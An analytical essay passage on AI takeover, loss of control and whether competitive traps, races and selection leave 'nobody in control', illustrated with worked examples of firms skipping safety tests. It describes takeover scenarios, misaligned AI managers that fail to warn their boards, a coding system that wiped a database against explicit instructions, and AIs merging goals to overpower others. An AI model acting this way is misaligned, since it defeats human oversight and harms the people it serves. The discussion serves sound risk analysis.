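On a broad definition, an AI takeover is any future in which AI systems with goals that are undesirable by human standards make the most consequential decisions. Critch's production web story and the first part of Christiano's essay both fit this definition, as takeovers by many systems that each successfully pursue a badly chosen target. That target is output in Critch's story. Christiano's systems pursue a much richer mixture of human approval and official statistics, so people have a better chance of surviving in his story.

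This definition is about who makes the decisions, but the ten firms that skipped their safety tests made all the decisions in their industry and still didn't get what they wanted. People who classify Christiano's story as a takeover also say that it is not a big departure from the present. They suggest imagining today's powerful corporations and states replaced by machines with similar goals. Those machines might have no more control over the world's direction than corporations and states have now.

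Christiano doubts that competition is the main problem in the production web. He would expect an AI manager that really served its company's shareholders to warn the board about what was coming, or to spend the company's wealth on securing food and oxygen for the shareholders. He concludes that the managers are misaligned in the ordinary way. Critch replies that the boards gave up some of their control themselves. Meetings to check that the AI was still doing what they wanted slowed the company down, so each board held fewer of them, while wishing that the other boards would stop cutting theirs. Critch also warns against treating an almost perfectly aligned system as perfect, because small errors compound, just as 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero.

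Carl Shulman, who built the model of racing teams with Armstrong and Bostrom, largely agrees with Christiano. He argues that a handful of governments could force a slowdown, and that they are few enough to make a deal with one another. Honest AI advisers would tell their leaders that they were about to die along with everyone else, which would give them a strong reason to act. He thinks reaching such a deal would be more like avoiding nuclear war than like agreeing on the best climate policy. Critch is less confident. He puts the chance of a race between cultures that ends in human extinction this century at 10% or more, and the chance that a single power takes over the world at no more than about 3%.

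These numbers are personal judgements, and neither side has much evidence about how boards or governments would treat such advice. Shulman's argument is persuasive for a danger that would soon kill the leaders themselves, but much less so for a slow loss of privacy or leisure. Even if an honest adviser described that loss accurately, a president might not act on it because other problems were more urgent.

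As usually defined, "loss of control" can happen without an AI taking over. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, collected a range of published definitions, and none of the ones they quote requires anybody to gain control. The *International AI Safety Report* describes AI systems that operate "outside of anyone's control", with no clear way of regaining it. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Stix and colleagues point out that, by that wording, loss of control has arguably happened already. A coding system recently wiped a company's database despite explicit instructions not to change anything, but it did not take control of the company.

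Stix and colleagues propose a scale that runs from small deviations, through disasters that people can contain at great cost, to human extinction. The scale measures how much harm an event does and how hard it is to stop, but not who is in charge afterwards. They also leave out gradual disempowerment because it is so uncertain. The definitions they quote all concern AI systems that escape or defy human control. These definitions would probably not cover a production web in which every board could switch off its own AI at any time, but none did because its company would fail.

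In some disasters, nobody is in control at any stage. In what Critch calls a *flash war*, two countries each set up a system to detect an attack and retaliate with full force. One system malfunctions, and the war that follows kills everyone, though no human or AI wanted it. In one version the machines launch the weapons themselves, and in another they misinform human officers who have orders to launch them.

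### A transition to deliberate steering

Even if nobody is steering the world now, somebody might be later. The Choice Transition is a proposed historical shift after which any new forces that shape the world would be deliberately chosen. In the past, each great force produced the next one blindly. Physics gave rise to life, evolution to people who could pass on ideas, and culture to markets and states. People can look ahead, but so far they do it well only on a small or medium scale, such as when they construct a building or run a vaccination campaign.

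To bring this shift about, a powerful enough agent or coalition would need the foresight to understand and influence new forces as they emerged. It would also have to care a lot about the distant future, and its members would have to be able to act together on their decisions. The world currently falls far short on all three conditions. But a party that met them could prevent any new force from growing strong enough to displace it, so the shift would probably be permanent.

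Many people with different wishes could make the transition together, without a single ruler, if they could foresee harmful pressures and agree to prevent them. They could still make most of their decisions separately. A liberal democracy with sufficiently well-informed voters might manage this. Its citizens would still disagree and compete, but they would avoid results that none of them wanted. They would not need to be all-powerful, so an earthquake could still surprise them and a new moral argument could still change their minds. A singleton, by contrast, might never make the transition, because a world government that cared little about the distant future could gradually lose control.

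AI could help with foresight and coordination. It could forecast the long-run effects of a policy, or negotiate thousands of agreements that people are too busy to discuss and submit them for approval. Two companies that didn't want to reveal their secrets to each other could give them to a pair of AI negotiators, then delete the negotiators once they had found a fair deal. AI could also end competition by concentrating power. A small group might be able to run a whole country in detail without relying on deputies it couldn't fully trust or on the cooperation of workers.

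The same technology could crowd out steering. A company can now spend money on things its owners value for their own sake, partly because its rivals cannot easily expand to take its place and partly because the people who own and run those rivals also have consciences. AI-run rivals might have neither limitation. The people who proposed the idea of a Choice Transition still think one is very likely eventually. They expect even fiercely competitive AI systems to work for somebody, who could eventually use them to reach an agreement. They concede that this might fail if too many systems escaped oversight, or if the world became more complex faster than anyone's foresight improved.

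Much of the argument for this view is the amount of time available. If there is a 5% chance in each century that somebody completes the transition, and it is then permanent, the chance that it has happened is 92% after fifty centuries and more than 99% after a hundred. These figures depend on the chance staying constant and on control being permanent. If the 5% chance halves every century, because competition is settling into the permanent equilibrium that Assadi describes, the total chance never reaches 10%. If control is as likely to break down in any century as it is to form, the world will in the long run be under somebody's control only half the time.

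The timing of the transition also matters, because the transition can prevent an evolutionary future only if it happens before competition changes what the actors want. On Assadi's second route, that change comes before anyone takes control, so the result would still be an evolutionary future even with somebody in control.

### Could advanced AIs act as one?

The transition might come early if AI systems could cooperate much better than people do. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Assadi quotes, wrote in 2022 that "any system of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent". People who hold this view expect that an AI could modify itself so that it was certain to keep a promise, and then prove that certainty to others by showing them its code.

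Suppose an AI runs each of the ten firms and publishes its program before anyone acts. Each program runs the safety tests if the other nine programs are identical to it, and otherwise skips them. If all ten firms publish this program, every firm tests and ends at 0. If one firm publishes a different program, the other nine skip their tests, and that firm ends at −7 if it skips too or −9 if it tests. No firm can gain by publishing a different program, so no outside authority has to enforce the arrangement.

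The inspections would not have to be very reliable. A firm that secretly skipped its tests would end at +2 if the others failed to notice. If they noticed before acting, they would all skip theirs too, and the firm would end at −7. A firm therefore gains by cheating only if the chance of detection is less than two in nine, or about 22%. But the arrangement collapses if even one firm cannot or will not publish the agreed program, because the other nine then all go back to skipping their tests.

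In a 2025 talk, *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, Carlsmith points out that all such attempts have the advantage that nobody wants a competition to continue when it makes every participant worse off. Two sides in an arms race would both rather have smaller arsenals and spend the savings on something else, so better technology for making and keeping promises would help both, though it would not help against a rival that simply liked building weapons.

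A reader of *What failure looks like* suggested that AI systems could also go beyond making promises by merging their goals and becoming copies of one another, which would spare an AI-run economy the usual difficulties of getting people to work together. In this scenario, some countries might forbid such mergers, but others would allow them for the competitive advantage, and this competition between countries would lead to one AI controlling a whole economy and being able to overpower everyone else.

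The forecast *AI 2027* describes a more peaceful possibility. AI systems from the United States and China jointly design a new AI, Consensus-1, whose first duty is to enforce the treaty between them. A reply to *Gradual paths to collective flourishing* used this example to argue that coordination should be fairly easy for superintelligent systems if people can align them.

The ten programs work only because each firm can read and understand the others, so Assadi's doubts about neural networks apply here. He accepts that AI systems might redesign themselves to be more transparent to make cooperation easier, but methods of deception may also improve. He reports a suggestion that the cheating program that won the 2015 disarmament contest might have failed if the contest had used a language in which people can prove mathematically what a program does. Even then, one side could exploit a misunderstanding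 about what the two had agreed to prove.

Some facts are also dangerous to share. The United States might want to show that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack, but the evidence might help an enemy prevent the retaliation. Assadi thinks cryptography may one day solve this problem, because a technique called a *zero-knowledge proof* can show that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

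Even if the parties were completely honest, they would still have different interests. Assadi considers the hope that compromise will be easier in a richer world, because people usually value an extra dollar less as they become wealthier and so have less reason to risk a fight. He points out that this is a fact about present human psychology and could change. An AI that valued its millionth factory as much as its first would not become easier to satisfy as it grew richer.

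If AI systems did learn to coordinate this well, someone would probably control the future, whether humans or the AI systems themselves. Loyal systems could arrange a bargain among their owners, leaving humans in control, while systems with goals of their own would bargain for themselves. Yudkowsky's claim is therefore a serious challenge to the third category, but it is a prediction about very advanced AI. Less capable systems could compete for years before they were able to cooperate so well, and could change a great deal in that time.

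### Agreements so far

States have sometimes restrained a competition without help from AI. Assadi's example is the campaign against CFCs, ozone-damaging chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required its members to halve their production and use of the main CFCs, and later amendments required them to phase these chemicals out almost completely. The protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined, which penalized them for staying out. Poorer countries got more time and, later, financial help. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

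This is good evidence that rival states can jointly control an outcome, at least on a narrow issue. But it was an easier case than most, because a fairly small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, they could develop substitutes, and no country weakened its army by giving the chemicals up.

The Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed in 1946, would have affected armies a great deal. An international authority would have owned or managed all dangerous nuclear activities and inspected every country. No government could have used a veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. But the Americans would give up their bombs only after the controls were in place, and the Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed first, so each side was asking the other to take the first risk. The plan never took effect, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

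Later nuclear agreements required less. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps countries with civilian nuclear power and, as Assadi explains, withholds this help from those it finds trying to build weapons in violation of the treaty. It cannot use force against them, and a country can leave the treaty with three months' notice, as North Korea announced it was doing in 2003. Although the treaty gives nobody the power to end this dangerous competition, it has slowed it, and far fewer countries have built nuclear weapons than could have.

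Rules for AI developers have mostly concerned what each company does with its own models. Stix and colleagues describe several that deal with loss of control. California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers of the most advanced AI to identify, respond to and report critical safety incidents, and the EU's Code of Practice commits companies to assessing and reducing the risk of losing control. Some companies have also voluntarily promised to test for abilities that could help a model undermine human control. Such rules can relieve competitive pressure if they make every rival take the same precautions. But a duty to test and report does not limit how powerful the next model may be, and a state's law does not bind developers who operate entirely outside its jurisdiction.

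Companies might try to agree on such limits among themselves, but competition law could hinder them. Regulators are suspicious when rivals promise one another to hold back, since companies also keep prices high that way. Critch mentions competition law as one reason the boards in his story fail to reach a bargain. He still wants to keep some competition. He supports a proposal by Clark and Hadfield for a market in which organisations compete to supply good regulation, because the pressure to improve might help oversight keep up with the technology.

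### The power to stop competition

An agreement that reliably stopped dangerous competition everywhere would need someone who could find and stop whoever broke it. Carlsmith considers what this would mean in the essay *When "yang" goes wrong*, which uses "yang" for the urge to control the world rather than let it be. His example is Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch*. Alexander admits that central control risks another Stalin and that freedom from all central authority leaves people stuck in traps, but by the end he wants to install a "Gardener" over the entire universe to protect human values. Carlsmith concludes that Alexander is willing to accept a substantial part of the risk of another Stalin to escape the traps.

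Yudkowsky often seems to accept it too. He thinks somebody will have to use AI to prevent everyone else from building AI that destroys the world. He illustrates how much power this would take with the example of burning all the world's GPUs, the chips AI runs on, though he says he does not recommend it. Carlsmith asks what else an actor with that much power could do.

Carlsmith shares much of Yudkowsky's concern about AI, and he does not claim that the risk is never worth taking. But he objects to a simplified picture in which agents differ only in their goals and power. In that picture, an AI that seizes the universe is wrong only because it has the wrong goals, and a person who did the same with the right goals would be doing well. Carlsmith thinks this leaves out painful lessons, especially from the twentieth century. Individual rights, open societies and checks and balances all reflect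 a suspicion of anyone who seeks great power, including people who say they mean well.

These protections work largely by dividing power among people who can resist one another, so they are hard to combine with an authority that nobody can resist. A treaty that its members can leave is safer in this respect, because they can escape it if it turns out badly, but the competition can start again once enough of them have left.

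## What separates control by nobody from control by many

The members of a working treaty seem to have joint control that the ten firms in the safety-testing example lack, although each firm acts freely and nobody gives it orders. To explain the difference, we need a stricter idea of control than having an effect on what happens.

### An aim and the power to reach it

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed in *Elbow Room* (1984), a book about free will, that A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants it to be in. A must therefore have a preference among those states and be able to bring about more than one of them. A passenger on a northbound train may want to go north, but she doesn't control the train, because it would take her north even if she wanted to go south.

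Causing an outcome is not enough to control it. Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, illustrates this with remote control and ballistic trajectories. A gunner causes a shell to land where it does but cannot change its course after firing, whereas someone flying a model plane by radio can correct for a gust of wind. Similarly, a generation cannot correct most of its effects on the distant future, and often does not intend them.

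An agent may get the result it wanted by luck. Shepherd (2013), in *The contours of control*, describes Frankie, a hopeless batter who shuts his eyes, swings hard and hits the home run he intended. His intention caused the home run, but he would probably have missed if the pitch had arrived an inch higher or a mile an hour faster. Shepherd therefore measures control by how often an agent succeeds in carrying out the same intention across many different circumstances. If Bill aims at the bullseye in 100 such circumstances and hits it 11 times, his control over hitting it is 0.11. If he lands within an inch of it 46 times, his control over getting that close is 0.46. On this account, control comes in degrees, and the figure depends on how exact a result one asks for and which circumstances one includes.

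A high success rate does not prove control, because the outcome might have happened anyway. Suppose the ten firms would skip their tests whatever they wanted. Whenever they all wanted speed, they would get it, so Shepherd's measure would give them perfect control over going fast. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by defining control as the ability to set attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, because the sun will rise tomorrow whatever anyone does. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) applies a similar check to a single person. An intention to raise an arm makes the difference to whether it rises if the arm would have stayed down without the intention, and if the same intention would also have raised the arm in other similar circumstances.

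Someone can control a system without giving it orders. Chin and colleagues discuss two social theorists, Watson and Brezovec, who call control a collapsing fantasy. In their view, nobody can command a political system from outside. An outsider can only disturb it, and does best to watch how it works and adjust the conditions around it. Chin and colleagues reply that anybody who does this well enough to get reliable results is in control, if imperfectly, just as a shepherd with a good dog controls a flock without commanding each sheep. That seems right, and it matters for competition because a regulator can exert control by fining careless firms, without running any of them.

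### Four tests for a group

Chin and colleagues extend their definition to groups and argue that a group doesn't need a leader. One of their examples is Nicolas Bourbaki, the shared pen name of a group of mathematicians formed in France in the 1930s. The group wanted to put modern mathematics on a rigorous, abstract footing, and its members criticised every draft together. But they had little to gain by undercutting one another. Chin and colleagues leave for later work the situations studied in game theory, in which members of a group can often gain by undercutting each other.

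The four tests below are meant to cover those situations. They build on the definitions above, but none of those writers proposes them as a set, and the verdicts that follow are inferences from an invented example.

- *Single choice*: would the outcome be different if one agent chose differently?
- *Joint choice*: would it be different if all of them did?
- *Agreement*: do they have a way to decide together and hold one another to the decision?
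- *Newcomers*: would their decision survive the arrival of somebody who ignores it?

If only one agent passes the single-choice test, that agent may control the outcome alone. If nobody passes, the agents may still control it together, as voters usually do. The joint-choice test is easy to pass because it requires only that the group have some power over the result. The agreement test shows whether the group can use that power on purpose.

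People can reach and keep an agreement without a parliament, as the fishers of Alanya did by using a lottery and watching one another. But a formal procedure may have no effect. In May 2026, on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, Starbucks Korea promoted a tumbler it called a "tank", using a slogan that reportedly came from an AI tool. Chin and colleagues recount that seven people took part in a four-stage approval process, but some signed off without opening the attachments, and somebody reportedly added the slogan later without submitting it for approval.

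Keeping to a joint decision is a bit like self-control. Shepherd imagines a couple, Jim and Kim, who both love strong beer and intend to lose weight. Jim plans to lose 15 pounds in a month but keeps giving in and loses 7, while Kim feels the same temptation and still loses the 10 she planned. A group whose members each gain by cheating is in Jim's position unless it has fines, inspections or strong habits.

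### Ten careless firms, four histories

Suppose none of the ten firms in an industry runs safety tests. As before, a firm that skips the tests gains 3 but lowers every firm's profit, including its own, by 1. Each firm also earns an ordinary profit of 8, so each makes 1 in total, when it would make 8 if all ten ran the tests. The industry could have reached this state in at least four ways.

- *Shared taste*: All ten firms like to get products out fast and think it well worth the lost profit. They have never discussed the matter.
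- *Trap*: All ten would rather live in an industry that tests, but each gains 2 by skipping, whatever the others do.
- *Compromise*: Five firms want tests and five want speed. Their trade association, which can fine its members, decides that nobody has to test but everybody must pay into a fund for accident victims.
- *Replacement*: Ten earlier firms all wanted tests, signed a pact and kept it. Then ten newcomers, who had signed nothing, entered the market and never tested. The earlier firms lost money and closed.

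In the first three histories, a new factory costs so much that few newcomers could enter, while in the fourth, entry is cheap. The outcome is whether the industry's products are generally safe, and one careful firm among ten would not change that. For the replacement history, the answers refer to the ten earlier firms.

| History | Does one firm's choice matter? | Does a choice by all ten? | Can they agree and enforce it? | Would a pact to test survive newcomers? | What the firms have |
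|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared taste | No | Yes | No | Yes, if few came | What they want, without control |
| Trap | No | Yes | Not yet | Yes, if few came | A joint power they do not use |
| Compromise | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if few came | Diffuse control |
| Replacement | No | Yes, for a time | Yes | No | Control that they lose |

The firms that all prefer speed get the outcome they want, but they have no more control over it than the firms in the trap. If they had wanted tests instead, each would still have gained 2 by skipping them, and the outcome would have been the same. If they belonged to an association that could enforce testing, the same outcome would count as their choice. People's approval of a competitive outcome is therefore weak evidence that they control it.

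In the compromise, by contrast, the firms control the outcome, even though none got its first choice and five may feel that they lost. The association could have enforced tests as easily as it enforces payments, so a different balance of wishes among the firms would have produced a different rule. This is why Assadi counts any deal within the bargaining range as a chosen future.

### An unused power

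Defenders of diffuse control would count the unused power of the firms in the trap as a form of control, but a sceptic can answer that power is worth little if nobody knows how to use it.

Shepherd's measure of control suggests how to settle this, although he applies it to individuals. Suppose firms in 100 similar traps tried to set up a pact, and the pact held in 11 of them. Their control over escaping would be 0.11, like Bill's over the bullseye. If it held in 82, we would hardly call such industries out of control, even before anybody had tried to set up a pact. On this measure, control by nobody and control by many are the two ends of a scale, and traps can lie anywhere between them.

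Any estimate of how often rival states can coordinate would depend heavily on which past attempts it counts. The CFC treaty succeeded and the Baruch Plan failed, so attempts to control refrigerants would suggest a higher success rate than attempts to control new weapons. A fair sample for a dispute about the long-run future would include attempts that faced changes of government, recessions and new technologies, since any lasting agreement will have to survive them. Nobody has assembled such a sample, so the claim that humanity could coordinate if it really wanted to is a guess about how often such attempts succeed.

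### How newcomers can defeat a unanimous choice

Unlike the firms in the trap, the careful firms in the replacement history agreed unanimously, enforced the agreement and never broke it. But once ten newcomers were skipping tests, each careful firm made 8 − 10 = −2, while each newcomer made 8 + 3 − 10 = 1. No firm changed its policy, but the careful firms closed, and the ten newcomers went on making 1 each.

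Any one of the careful firms could have saved itself by dropping its tests, which would have raised its result from −2 to 0. If all ten had done this, all twenty firms would have lost 9. (For simplicity, the example assumes that extra firms take no customers from the others, which would make things worse for everyone.)

With only eight careless newcomers, the careful firms would have broken even and the pact would have survived. Careful firms with large reserves could also have survived some years of losses. A trap becomes selection when losses eliminate the agents who made the choice, so they can no longer keep to it. A fine of more than 2 would have protected the careful firms, but only if it applied to every seller, including those that had not signed the pact.

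One could object that the newcomers also belong to the "many", so the choice was never unanimous. That is true once they have entered the market, but they did not exist at the start, so nobody could have asked them. No actual group can make an agreement that includes everyone who might ever want to enter a market. The careful firms needed power over people who had not agreed, which is much more than the ability to agree among themselves.

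Another problem with the replacement history is that anyone who interviewed the industry's ten firms afterwards would find that they had always skipped tests and were content to continue. This would look just like a shared taste. The interviewer would have to ask the firms that had closed to see that somebody had lost control. Assadi's definition deals with this by fixing the reference point before the competition began.

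### Selection as the controller

If no firm steered the industry to this outcome, did selection? If so, something would control the future, though it would be neither a human nor an AI.

Selection behaves a little like an agent with a goal. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) describes two marks of goal-directed behaviour, using the example of a dung beetle leaving a pile of dung to escape its competitors. The beetle is persistent, because it finds a way out even if an obstacle forces it back towards the pile for a while. It is also plastic, meaning it moves away wherever in the pile it starts. The growing share of careless firms in a market can show both marks. It grows towards 100% whether it starts at 1% or 30%, and if a scandal sets it back, it starts to grow again. But a river also flows downhill around a boulder, from wherever on the hill it begins, so these marks alone cannot establish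 that something has an aim in the sense that control requires.

In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), according to Wilson's review, the philosopher of biology Samir Okasha separates two habits of thought. One treats the products of selection as agents, as when a biologist says that a cactus grows spines to keep animals from eating it. The other treats selection itself as an agent that picks and discards. Okasha thinks the first is often justified and the second often leads to confusion. According to a summary of his later paper, *Concepts of Agency in Biology*, biologists who speak of organisms "as if" they were agents do not usually mean to include the evolutionary process, and they leave open whether organisms really have the attributes of agency.

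Okasha's condition for treating something as an agent is *unity of purpose*. An organism qualifies if its traits evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal, its own reproductive success. Some organisms do not fully qualify. In certain flowering plants, mitochondrial genes cause male sterility, which helps those genes spread but makes no sense as a goal of the whole plant. Groups often fail the condition because their members have selfish interests, so Okasha accepts a group as an agent only when it resembles a superorganism. By that standard, the ten firms in the trap are not an agent, since each has a reason to do what all of them regret, though the trade association comes closer to being one.

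Wilson objects that unity is rarely all or nothing. People have conflicting wishes and we still call them agents, so he doubts that the condition can tell us exactly when to stop treating something as an agent. His point supports the idea that joint control comes in degrees, but it gives less support to the idea that selection is an agent, because selection has no wishes that could conflict.

Selection does not even reliably achieve the goal people usually attribute to it. Wilson reports Okasha's conclusion that no theory justifies the general claim that natural selection maximises fitness (reproductive success). The replacement history shows how this can happen in a market. Selection replaced ten firms that each made 8 with ten that each make 1. At each moment it favoured whichever firms were doing better than their neighbours, and this made the whole industry poorer.

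Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, agrees that treating selection as an agent probably does more harm than good, though it may help beginners. He notes that Darwin was uneasy about describing nature this way, and that the philosopher Hannah Rubin has defended the practice. Dennett complicates the question because he liked to write about natural selection as if it had reasons. If as-if reasons are enough, it is unclear why as-if wants would not be enough for control.

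As-if wants could be enough for some purposes. A biologist who asks what selection "wants" may correctly predict a cactus's spines. But control in Dennett's own sense requires that A could drive B into a different state if A wanted something different. We can imagine one regulator who wants safer products and another who wants cheaper ones, and compare what happens under each. To imagine selection "wanting" something different, we would have to imagine a different market, such as one where customers punish carelessness. The change in the market would then explain the new result, and the as-if want would add nothing. *On the emergence of history's reins*, an essay about the Choice Transition, adds that biological evolution can seem intentional but cannot plan ahead.

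The question of control does not depend on whether selection is a cause, because a cause, such as an earthquake, can control nothing. Many biologists treat selection as a cause of evolution, but some people would deny that it is one. *Natural selection according to Darwin* argues that the *Origin of Species* presents selection as the effect of other processes that people can observe directly. On that reading, the newcomers' entry and the careful firms' bankruptcies were the only causes, and "selection" is our name for their combined result.

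### Capitalism as an agent

In *Machinic Desire*, an essay from the early 1990s, the British philosopher Nick Land described the history of capitalism as an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence that has to assemble itself out of its enemy's resources. In his account, humans supply those resources while thinking they are pursuing their own ends.

Land's claim is hard to believe if taken literally, since nothing in the future can hire anyone in the present, but his style makes it hard to know how literally to take him. A more modest reading is that profits buy machines, machines bring more profits, and the process rewards whoever removes an obstacle to it, including obstacles that people care about. That could be true without a hidden intelligence. If a government bans a profitable trade, smugglers may find a way around the ban. Their desire for money fully explains this,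 even if it can look as if capital itself had found the way.

A market has something like the machinery of control. Chin and colleagues say that a control loop needs to repeatedly sense what is going on, decide what to do and intervene. In Hayek's tin market, prices and buyers together do all three. The market is a bit like a thermostat, except that a thermostat has a setting that somebody chose.

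Chin and colleagues also distinguish the *entity* that sets a goal from the *system* it uses to reach it. The market can be a system without an entity, which seems a better description than Land's. It responds to millions of small aims while nobody sets an aim for the whole. A government can sometimes become the entity. If it taxes carbon, for example, it uses prices to pursue a goal that buyers and sellers don't have to share. If Land were right, governments that tried this would always fail or would secretly be serving capital. Some do fail, but pollution laws have made the air in many cities much cleaner.

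The parody about Mot, the invented god of missing technology, criticizes a milder version of the same mistake. One of its two speakers would keep Moloch as a rallying cry but stop using the name to explain why the world is the way it is. He also dislikes the term "coordination failure" because it suggests a sharp line between enough coordination and too little. We don't call it a technology failure when a car can't go faster than 80 miles an hour. He thinks discord is normal and that people slowly reduce it with inventions such as the limited liability company, which he ranks with the steam engine.

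This argument is persuasive about the world as a whole, where nobody can say how much coordination would be enough, but less so about particular traps. The ten firms would still skip tests under a fine of 1.9 but would stop under a fine of 2.1, so it is informative to say that they skip tests because no large enough fine exists. Moloch would be a poor explanation here because it leaves out how large the fine must be. A reader of the parody also pointed out that coordination differs from most missing inventions in one way: how people coordinate influences which technologies they build.

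### One condition with several causes

Selection, then, is not a controller, and neither is the market or Moloch. The remaining question is whether traps, races and selection belong together.

In traps, races and selection with open entry, the agents involved could have wanted something quite different for the world and still have been led by competitive pressure to much the same outcome. In a trap, the agents could change the outcome together but have no agreement to do so. A race is a trap that ends when one team wins. Before the end, all the teams might prefer to take more precautions, and afterwards the winner may control a great deal, although it never chose the risk that everyone ran. In selection with open entry, even a perfect agreement among those present may fail, because they also need some power over those who arrive later.

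"Nobody is in control" is a coherent category in roughly the way that suffocation is. Drowning, choking and breathing the wrong gas all endanger the brain by depriving it of oxygen, so it is useful to have one word for them, but a rescuer must know the cause to decide whether to pull the victim out of the water or open a window. Likewise, knowing that nobody is in control is informative, but it isn't enough to work out whether a binding promise would solve the problem. This conclusion is an inference from the tests, and a different definition of control could change it. If causing an outcome together already counts as controlling it, the category is empty.

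One kind can also turn into another. If managers see careful firms closing, they may drop their own tests in time to avoid closing too, and what would have been selection becomes a trap in which worried managers make the decisions. A trap becomes selection if its firms run out of money.

### Borderline cases

Chin and colleagues insist that control is always relative to who has it and at what level, so an outcome can be out of control at one level and under control at another. If a government could easily fine the ten careless firms tomorrow but does not bother to, their industry is under human control, though not under the firms' control. If the government holds back because it would lose the industry to a neighbouring country, the same four tests apply to the governments. This reasoning can be repeated up to the level of the whole world, where no outsider remains to impose a fine.

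At that level, Chin and colleagues say, humanity has no defined seat of authority, no explicit objectives and no designed control loop. Yet they write that humanity has largely been "in the driver's seat" in setting and achieving its goals, and cite the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases as an example of a collective agreement. These claims are hard to reconcile. Kyoto is also a weak example, because control by the paper's definition requires achieving goals as well as setting them. Governments set a goal, but the United States never ratified the protocol, Canada withdrew from it, and world emissions kept rising.

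Factory farming is harder to classify. *On the emergence of history's reins* gives it as an example of what happens when markets combine many people's wish to eat meat into a system that many of them find repugnant. Shoppers could change it only by acting together. Voters have a way to agree on change, because they can pass animal welfare laws, but cheap imports may undercut the farmers who obey them. How much control people have therefore probably depends largely on whether their country's laws cover imported meat.

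The same essay describes forces that people chose at first but can no longer easily change, such as old laws and political institutions. A competition that somebody set up for a purpose, which Assadi does not count as evolutionary, can also become hard to change. A ministry that makes schools compete is in control while it can still end the competition, but it is no longer in control if, forty years later, every attempt to end it fails.

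AI can also make many decision-makers depend on one supplier. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that, in 2025, three companies accounted for 88% of the use of language models that businesses build into their own software. Suppose all ten firms let the same model decide whether to run safety tests. If the supplier deliberately trained it to skip them, the supplier would control the outcome. If the model skipped them because of an unnoticed fault, all ten firms would have lost control at once and nobody would have gained it. Outsiders might be unable to tell these two cases apart for a long time.

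Cases are hardest when competition has changed what people want. *Group agents, moral competence and duty-bearers* distinguishes *positive control*, the general ability to form and revise one's goals in light of one's moral understanding and to act on them, from *negative control*, which one has if nobody else has the power to decide one's goals. Imagine a population that can vote, enforce its decisions and keep out newcomers, but whose ancestors spent a thousand years in fierce competition. It could have both kinds of control. Nobody is interfering with its goals, because selection is not an agent. This population controls its future by the four tests, but that future may still be an evolutionary one by Assadi's definition. The two descriptions are compatible because the tests concern what the population can do now, while the definition concerns what happened to its ancestors' aims.

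## Whether competition rewards values that few people hold

Competition can leave people's aims unchanged. If agents can keep their aims and still compete as hard as their rivals, the winners' aims will shape the future and somebody will control it. But if competition changes the aims of everyone who keeps competing, the winners will want whatever helped them win, and competition will have determined the outcome, not the aims people started with.

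In a 2025 talk, Carlsmith asks whether goodness can compete. He separates labour, the values that direct it, and the things valued. When a parent hires a guard to protect her children, the guard supplies the labour, the parent supplies the values, and the children are what she values. Carlsmith expects that biological humans will eventually be unable to compete with AI at almost any job. Their values might still compete if AI systems earned money and fought wars on their behalf, and people then spent the proceeds on what they cared about.

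He finds this picture strange, but he uses it to distinguish two problems. It may be hard to make an AI serve good values, which is the usual alignment problem. But even an AI that served them perfectly could lose to competitors if the values themselves were a handicap.

### A race that everybody regrets

Carlsmith thinks people often confuse such a handicap, which helps one side at the other's expense, with a multipolar trap, which hurts everyone in it.

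His example of a trap is a race to settle the universe. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) imagined colonists who land at an "oasis" such as a star, build up resources there and launch *seeds*, craft that found further colonies. Nobody can enforce property rights over empty oases so far away, so whoever reaches one first gets it. If the colonists vary enough and colonization spreads for long enough, those at the front will be the ones who sustain the highest average speed.

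Suppose a seed takes 20 years to reach the next oasis and only 1 in 64 survives the trip. A new colony can launch two seeds after one year, and the number doubles with each further year it waits. Colonists who wait eight years launch 256 seeds, of which four survive. Those who leave after six years launch 64, and one survives. The patient colonists have more surviving offspring, but after ten trips they are 20 years behind and find the oases taken. Leaving after five years would be faster still, but on average only half a seed would survive, so the line would die out. In Hanson's model, colonists at the frontier end up leaving as early as they can without dying out, so each colony founds just one more on average. He compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

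Suppose two civilisations compete for 100 galaxies. A civilisation that races burns 40% of the resources it captures, while one that expands slowly burns 10%. Colonists who wanted the stars for something other than fuel would regret racing, because it leaves them less to use.

| | Galaxies taken | Galaxies left to use |
|---|---|---|
| Both go slowly | 50 each | 45 each |
| Only one races | Racer 90, other 10 | Racer 54, other 9 |
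| Both race | 50 each | 30 each |

Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both end up with 30 instead of 45. An enforceable agreement to go slowly would help both, even if one wanted to create happy people and the other wanted paperclips, because neither wants to waste galaxies.

Suppose one of them has *power-maximising values*, meaning that it wants growth and resources for their own sake. Carlsmith calls such values "locust-like", though he regrets that the word makes them sound like pests. This civilisation wants as many galaxies as it can take and does not care how many it burns. An agreement to go slowly would give it 50 galaxies, the same as an all-out race, and cheating would give it 90, so it has no reason to agree.

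Carlsmith concludes that agreement removes the trap but not the handicap. In this example, an enforceable deal could still limit the damage. The other civilisation could give up 60 galaxies to be left alone with 40, of which it could use 36. That is better than 30, but the power-maximiser still gains ten galaxies just because it wants something different.

Hanson's model illustrates both the handicap and the trap, because selection also changes what the colonists want. Those at the front come to value mainly whatever keeps them there, so a treaty signed at the start would have to bind descendants who no longer regretted burning resources. Hanson (2008) later wrote that the mix of "personalities" among our descendants would depend on how strongly they coordinated during a crucial era.

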